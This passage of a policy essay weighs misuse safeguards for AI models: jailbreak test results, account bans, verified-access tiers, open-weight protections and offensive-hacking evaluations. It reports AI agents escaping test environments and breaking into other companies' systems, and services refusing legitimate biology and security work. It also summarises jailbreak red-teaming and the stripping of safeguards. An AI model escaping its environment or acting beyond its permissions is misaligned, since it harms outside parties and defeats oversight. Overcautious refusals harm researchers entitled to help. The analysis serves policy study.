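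### How well the safeguards resist jailbreaks

Most published figures on jailbreaks come from the developers, who choose the tests and decide what counts as a success. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, had people attack their system for an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards for success. The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found no attack that worked on all eight and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on more than five. An older system had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found three or four in the new system, so finding only one is encouraging but might be partly luck.

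A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers disguised questions from a difficult science test in two of the ways attackers use, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. They warn that the drop varies a lot, so attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that automated attacks got Fable 5 to carry out forbidden cybersecurity tasks 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic ones. Outsiders seeking rewards found two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, and each worked only for a particular task. But Amazon researchers reported a workaround within days of the model's release, though Anthropic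 disputed its importance.

These disputes are hard to settle because people use "jailbreak" both for a trick that unlocks one trivial answer and for one that removes every restriction. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale that accounts for how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the trick works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level.

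The best outside evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But jailbreaking is getting harder. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

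If jailbreaking a model takes several hours of expert work, that will deter many casual criminals but not a state laboratory. How much this helps depends on the crime. A fraudster needs a jailbreak that keeps working while the developer searches its records for it, closes accounts and repairs the weakness, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need it to work only once.

The institute also found that protection varies greatly between providers. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes most of this difference to how much effort and money companies put into their defences, and says open-weight models are particularly hard to safeguard.

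### What account bans have achieved

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the accounts it bans. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, including a fraudulent employment scheme, hacking, a scam and several influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.

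The bans OpenAI announced in October 2026 illustrate what this work can do. Antoniuk reports that Russian operators had set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. A separate Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

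According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian influence operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI could therefore read what the operators claimed to have achieved and compare it with what had happened.

But the bans came late. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement. It is also unclear how much the bans hurt the operators. Much of the Russian centre's published work was original research by people it had recruited, and OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled operations from before AI. The operators can presumably continue without ChatGPT, but more slowly.

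Banned users can also move to another model. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had come back after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video generators. This is a good reason not to rely on one company's bans. Closed developers that share what they find can close accounts on several services at once, but they can't stop a user who moves to a downloaded model. A ban therefore does the most good when the closed model is much more useful to the attacker than anything available for download, and that advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

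These reports cover only the misuse that developers caught, and nobody knows how much they missed.

### Stronger abilities for verified users

With tiered access, a developer gives everyone a restricted service and relaxes the restrictions for people who prove who they are and why they need more. This suits requests like the one about the hospital, where the developer can learn much more from the user's identity than from the wording. The criminal would have to pass for a real testing firm as well as write a plausible request.

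The largest experiments so far are in cybersecurity. For Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic chose the participants itself and promised them up to $100 million in free usage. It later admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. OpenAI took a broader approach. A week after the Glasswing announcement, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users who passed its highest level of verification.

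Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October, and existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest. The table below gives the main rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages for its own programme, now called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
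|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Proof of professional testing work, staff background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Review in collaboration with the US government, at most 25 users |
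| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models | Separate approval, and a further approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

The firm that tests the hospital would need Anthropic's Red Team Access. It could qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify by showing that it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Because the hospital is a client, the firm would also need a second approval, under which the firm's own staff operate the model and the hospital receives only the finished results. Anthropic forbids some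 uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also generally requires participants to let it retain their data, so they give up more privacy than users with less dangerous tools.

Verification can fail too. OpenAI found a fault in how it verified individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply. Someone could also steal an approved account, so both companies require strong login security.

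The biggest problem for honest users is that the ordinary service refuses too much. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that after the model returned in July, some users complained that it wouldn't answer basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that without the broad block it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a fair defence of the release, but a vaccine researcher who needed the best model that summer still couldn't use it for their work. Anthropic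 has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

Mishcon de Reya describes a similar problem for security testers, whom models may refuse to help even when they have a contract and written permission. In July 2026 the firm said that running open weights locally was the only reliable way to do such work. It also pointed to OpenAI's escaped agents, which had reduced restrictions when they attacked Hugging Face, while the defenders had to use commercial models that limited the abilities they needed. The firm's preferred solution was tiered access with real accountability.

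The October rules partly achieve this, provided that approval is quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and that the company approved the researcher's application that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A company under attack can't wait that long, so it needs to apply beforehand. Approved users may still have some permitted work blocked.

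Tiered access also gives developers considerable power over other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it.

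In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the new checks to banks' checks on their customers, and notes that people can no longer do offensive security research on these services anonymously. The comparison is good, except that banks follow laws written by governments, while Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own rules. An independent researcher they turn down can reapply, or use an open-weight model without asking anyone.

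## What can still be controlled after a model's weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use, withdraw it or fix every copy at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes two less obvious problems. A closed service can put a hidden mark in its text and images so that other people can recognise them as AI-made, but someone running a downloaded model can leave the mark out. Companies also build many products on a few open models, so one flaw can end up in all of them. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

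Once one person strips the safeguards from a published model and shares the result, people without the skill to do this themselves can download it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already holds thousands of stripped versions of advanced models. A published model's safeguards therefore have to withstand the most skilled person willing to share the result, not a typical user. Developers have to take most of the measures available to them before release.

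### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, some of which would help a person make a weapon. Before training, a developer can use a classifier to find and remove the dangerous documents. An attacker who later removes the model's refusals then gains little, because the model never learned the dangerous information. The attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

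In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that excluded dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

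An Anthropic experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%.

Filtering training data fails if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge when using the model, for example by connecting it to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. Researchers also don't know exactly which training text produces which ability, so they may discard the wrong documents. This problem is probably worse for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant, but a model that understands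 software well enough to repair it will also understand how to break it. Z.AI titled its announcement of GLM-5.3, an August 2026 model, *Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities*.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In July 2026 AE Studio, working with Anthropic, introduced GRAM, a modular training method meant to avoid this problem. It puts what a model learns from each category of dangerous text into a separate module. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to verified scientists through a closed service. In experiments, switching off different modules in a single model had roughly the same effect as training a separate model with each category filtered out.

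The largest model in those experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. Its tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate.

### Training a model to resist alteration

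Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge in the model but try to make its safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer can repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that the next attack works less well. Ideally, removing the safeguards would then take about as much work as training the model again. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

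So far neither has worked reliably. Tse and colleagues review research in which a few steps of fine-tuning often undid such protections. In one case, attackers recovered supposedly erased knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Even successful erasure may not help much with a capable model, because an attacker can supply the missing facts in the prompt.

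Tests can also overstate how well safeguards resist tampering. A developer might call safeguards durable because they survived three kinds of fine-tuning, but an attacker can use a fourth kind, edit the weights directly or merge the model with another one. Claims of tamper resistance therefore deserve less confidence than claims that a closed service resists jailbreaks, because the developer of a closed service can at least respond when someone finds a new attack.

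### Staged release and licences

In a staged release, the developer starts with access it can withdraw and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened it to more people through its own service, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can also stop partway, for instance by letting only approved researchers download the model, though weights shared this way can leak, as the first LLaMA's did.

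The delay gives defenders time to find and fix existing flaws, but it helps less with flaws introduced later. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before ordinary users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this, producing working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Shipping updates faster would help more than giving security firms a few weeks of early access, since they can't fix flaws that nobody has introduced yet.

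Licence terms control much less. A developer can sue a company that breaks them, which matters to businesses with lawyers and assets but not to an anonymous criminal. Many licences don't try to prevent misuse. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), for example, describes the licence for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, as a standard permissive licence with one added condition. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. According to Tse and colleagues, when a licence forbids certain uses, the restriction often disappears after someone alters the model and uploads it again.

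### How far open models trail closed ones

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Estimates of that gap vary with the abilities researchers test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures rise by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

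Raschka's figures don't show open models steadily catching up with closed ones. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, using its own general index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but the methods differ too much to compare the two estimates directly.

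The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

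All of these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can access. Developers may have stronger private models, so open models are probably further behind the best models than the comparisons show. The danger from open models can also grow while the gap stays the same. If closed models become much better at hacking in the spring, a six-month gap means that anyone can download a model with similar skills in the autumn.

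### Marginal risk

Even a model whose safeguards all fail may have a low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk that exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to estimate marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor first names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails or one kind of weapon, then works out how much risk exists without open models and how well current defences cope. Next, the assessor looks for evidence of what the open model adds, perhaps by comparing people who have it with people who have only a search engine. Finally, the assessor judges how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the assessment. When they applied this method to earlier research, Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks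 and biological weapons.

In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt some attack 200 times a year, and 1.0% of attempts, or two, succeed with existing tools. A new open model would raise the success rate to 1.5%, or three attempts, so releasing it would add one successful attack a year.

Defenders can use the model too, and the harm they prevent must be subtracted from the total. If the model helps them prevent two successful attacks every five years, or 0.4 a year, the release adds a net 0.6 a year. If it helps them prevent more than one a year, the release makes people safer.

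The answer also depends heavily on what attackers could use otherwise. The table leaves out the defenders' gains.

| What attackers could use without the release | Success rate without it | Successes the release adds in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| An equally capable closed model that stops nine attackers in ten | 1.05% | 0.9 |
| A slightly weaker open model | 1.4% | 0.2 |
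| An equally capable open model | 1.5% | 0 |
| Existing tools, until an equally capable open model appears after three months | 1.0%, then 1.5% | 0.25 |

Publishing a model's weights may add no risk if another open model is already available, but the availability of a closed model with good safeguards barely reduces the added risk. The comparison with closed models therefore depends on how many attackers can get them to do the same things, and it is misleading to dismiss the risk of an open release just because closed models are capable of them.

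Small increases still add up across releases. If five developers each publish a model that raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, each adds only 0.2 successes a year, but together they add one, as many as the single release did. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, but no developer is responsible for the total.

The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed. A model that makes an attack cheaper may encourage more people to try. With 300 attempts at a 1.5% success rate, there would be 4.5 successes, and the release would have added 2.5.

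### What the biology trial found

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

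This is good news, particularly because the participants did physical work instead of answering questions on paper. But those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The hypothetical rise from 1.0% to 1.5% is a 1.5-fold increase, well within that range.

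The trial also tested only models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what later models can do. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was level with the best public closed model of early September 2026, which was more than a year newer than those in the trial. The trial didn't cover people with some laboratory training, who might make better use of a model's advice. The result supports the view that mid-2025 models gave novices little help with hard laboratory work, but someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether that is still true.

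### Kimi K3 and its successor

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

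In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

The safety firm Irregular reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest set, though it was considerably better than earlier open models at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from mistakes.

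Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the government tests. The institutes had turned off the closed models' service-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but a member of the public would have encountered those safeguards. An attacker could therefore choose between a weaker model that helped freely and stronger ones that often refused. The simulated company was easier to attack than a well-run real one because it had no staff or security software trying to stop the intruder.

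Kimi K3 was not unusual among open models. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it published the weights eleven days later. However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the UK institute's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers did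 not need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42.

The model might have been even better at hacking without Moonshot's reduction. But anyone can now download a model that can do roughly what Anthropic had thought it necessary to restrict five months earlier. That makes the marginal risk of open models in cybersecurity harder to dismiss. The number of real attacks the model will add is still unknown, because these tests don't count attempts by criminals or the flaws that defenders fix with the same model.

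### Are safety rules for open models pointless?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that requiring safeguards can still be worthwhile even if attackers can strip out any of them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he objects to the apparent exclusion of open models from the government's voluntary review.

MacCarthy points out that models can do harm in ordinary use, when nobody has tampered with them. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. An outside testing company set up a test of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, incorrectly, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason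 why publishing them should excuse Meta from the same tests. He is right about accidents, because an honest user has no reason to remove the training that prevents them.

He argues less convincingly that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. Customers normally fine-tune a closed model on the developer's own service, where the developer can inspect the training data and refuse the job. Distillation produces a different model, usually a less capable one.

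Developers can better address the worry about stripped safeguards by stripping them before testing. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models in every way a skilled outsider might and base the release decision on the most dangerous version they can produce. OpenAI did a version of this in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. Hundreds of stripped versions have appeared since, but they don't undermine the release decision, which already assumed someone would strip the safeguards. The weakness was that OpenAI made the decision alone, by its own standards.

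A rule of this kind needs some way to deal with a model that fails. MacCarthy wants to ban such models and enforce the ban through the companies that distribute and run them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face would have to remove the weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to refuse to run them. American law can reach these companies even if the developer is in Beijing.

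He quotes the usual reply from Tony Peng, an AI reporter, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." On this view, a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies. For the largest models, "minutes" is an exaggeration. According to Willison, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours on a fast connection of one gigabit per second, or a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. That is still much faster than any court could act, and the file fits on an ordinary hard drive.

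Running the model is harder than copying it, because a model of that size needs a cluster of expensive chips to run at useful speeds, and few people own one. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Most other people would have to rent computing power, and cloud companies could check who their customers are. This makes MacCarthy's proposal stronger than the reply suggests, at least for now. Such checks become less useful as smaller models, which need less hardware, gain the same abilities.

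Hosts and cloud companies would also struggle to recognise a banned model. A host can easily spot an exact copy of a file, but changing a single weight produces a different file. Researchers have developed methods for tracing an altered model to its original, though Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat them. A cloud company would have to inspect its customers' work to see which model they were running, and many customers rent computing because they expect privacy.

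MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control and to laws against child sexual abuse material, which reduce harm even though some people break them. The comparison works for crimes such as fraud and ransomware, where harm depends largely on how many people have the tool. Many would give up if using a banned model meant finding it on criminal forums and renting chips under a false name. The comparison is much weaker for a biological attack, where one determined group could cause most of the harm.

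It also does little about anyone beyond American reach, since Chinese sites such as ModelScope also host models. MacCarthy accepts this and looks to cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would require safety tests for any model sold in the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply before they publish.

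## The case open-source advocates make, and the replies

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July, is the main statement of the case for openness in 2026. Its signatories compare AI with software, where programmers began sharing code in the 1980s for anyone to study and improve, and that shared code now supports most of the internet. They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, and the signatories neither request nor reject mandatory testing before release.

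They also concede that once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer control them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The case for closed models rests on this, but they think the benefits of openness outweigh it.

The list of signatories grew quickly from the 25 names on Nvidia's original version, which included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 on 2 August. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft put it at more than 270 by 3 August. Microsoft has since closed the list.

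Many of these companies would profit from more open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that chip companies such as Nvidia gain from every additional model that creates demand for their hardware. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that people use to run downloaded models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they didn't train. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since they sell mostly closed models, but signing didn't commit them to publishing anything. The list also includes non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. The signatories may still be right, but the length of the list is poor evidence that they are.

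### Inspection by many researchers

The signatories argue that a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of its closed models. A hospital or bank has good reasons to look inside a model before relying on it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) suggests checking whether the model hides backdoors in the code it writes, repeats foreign propaganda or sends unauthorised emails to the police.

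Academic researchers depend on open weights too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Outsiders can't freely alter a closed model's weights to test how easily its safeguards can be removed.

But the comparison with software has limits. A programmer can find and fix a faulty line by reading source code, while nobody can read billions of weights that way. Researchers therefore learn about a model largely by running it and measuring what it does. They can do much of this with a closed model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it looked for jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science needs truly open-source models, not just weights. Without the training data, for example, a researcher who finds a fault may never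 learn what caused it.

Finding a fault in an open model also doesn't repair it, since the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version.

According to AI Frontiers, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. Most of this experimentation was probably not a search for faults, and some of it presumably removed safeguards.

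Open weights allow some research that a closed service prevents, but they don't guarantee that anyone will do it or that users will benefit. A closed developer could answer part of this argument by giving independent researchers deeper access, but it would still choose the researchers and could withdraw access if it disliked their findings.

### When a defender's model refuses to help

The best example of defenders needing open models comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But their requests had to include real attack commands and exploit code, and the services' safeguards, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked them.

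The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. They finished in hours work that usually takes days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance later that month, and in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* it urged regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

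Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers have since offered approved defenders models that refuse fewer requests, so a company that applies in advance might now get the help Hugging Face didn't. Such a company would still depend on the developer's approval, unlike one with its own copy of a model.

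Not every defender could do what Hugging Face did. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that people who run models locally usually have hardware only for small ones, which tend to be weaker than closed frontier models. A school facing a cyberattack, for example, is unlikely to have the hardware for a large model or staff who know how to run one.

The model that worked was also some months behind the frontier, so the episode is a strong reason to keep good open models available but a weaker reason to publish the most capable models as soon as they exist.

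### Attack and defence in software

The signatories' broader claim is that sharing powerful models helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point to a good precedent in software, the fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing, and fuzzers became a standard part of security work.

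AI models can also fix the software flaws they find. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most attacks also take several steps, and defenders may notice any of them.

Software may even have so few serious flaws that defenders can find nearly all of them. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes roughly this hope to Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos to find many bugs in its own software. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a theoretical reason for it in 2019, arguing that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

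A hypothetical program with 100 flaws illustrates why. Attackers and defenders have the same model, and each side independently finds the same share of the flaws, *p*. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders haven't fixed it. If the defenders fix everything they find, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If only half of their fixes reach users, the expected number is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

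| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix reaches users | Usable flaws if half the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If every fix reaches users, better models help attackers until both sides find half the flaws, and then they help defenders. If only half the fixes reach users, better models keep helping attackers until both sides find every flaw. The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, but it shows why it matters so much how quickly people install fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory offers little comfort to organisations that don't invest in defence.

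The early evidence on fixes is discouraging. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reviews the results Anthropic published on 22 May 2026, about six weeks into Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Of these, 1,587 proved to be real and serious, and Anthropic had reported about 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

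More fixes have presumably followed, but some organisations are slow to install them. Aspen Digital reports that the average time from a flaw's announcement to the first attack using it has fallen below one day. Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 days to 43. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a hospital can't always switch off a machine to update it.

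These figures weaken the argument for giving everyone the strongest models immediately. If defenders are short of people to check and install fixes, another model that finds flaws won't help them much, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that operators of critical systems hesitate to use AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, a concern that doesn't hold attackers back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

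Aspen Digital nevertheless opposes relying on restrictions, because open models are only months behind. It wants the government to give defenders models, along with the training and staff to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect a rough transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites when the internet was new, and they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk now. They write that restricting access might help in the short run, but only if people use the time to prepare.

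### Why biology is different

Amodei offers biology as a counterexample to the letter's claim about defenders. A software company can copy a fix to millions of devices at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, approved, manufactured and then injected into each person. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid vaccines, as an example of how long even a fast defence takes.

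*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which compares attack and defence in biology on five points. Attackers come out ahead on four:

- Pathogens multiply by themselves once released, while vaccines and treatments arrive slowly.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but vaccines and stockpiles cost billions.
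- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, but one failure of defence could be catastrophic.

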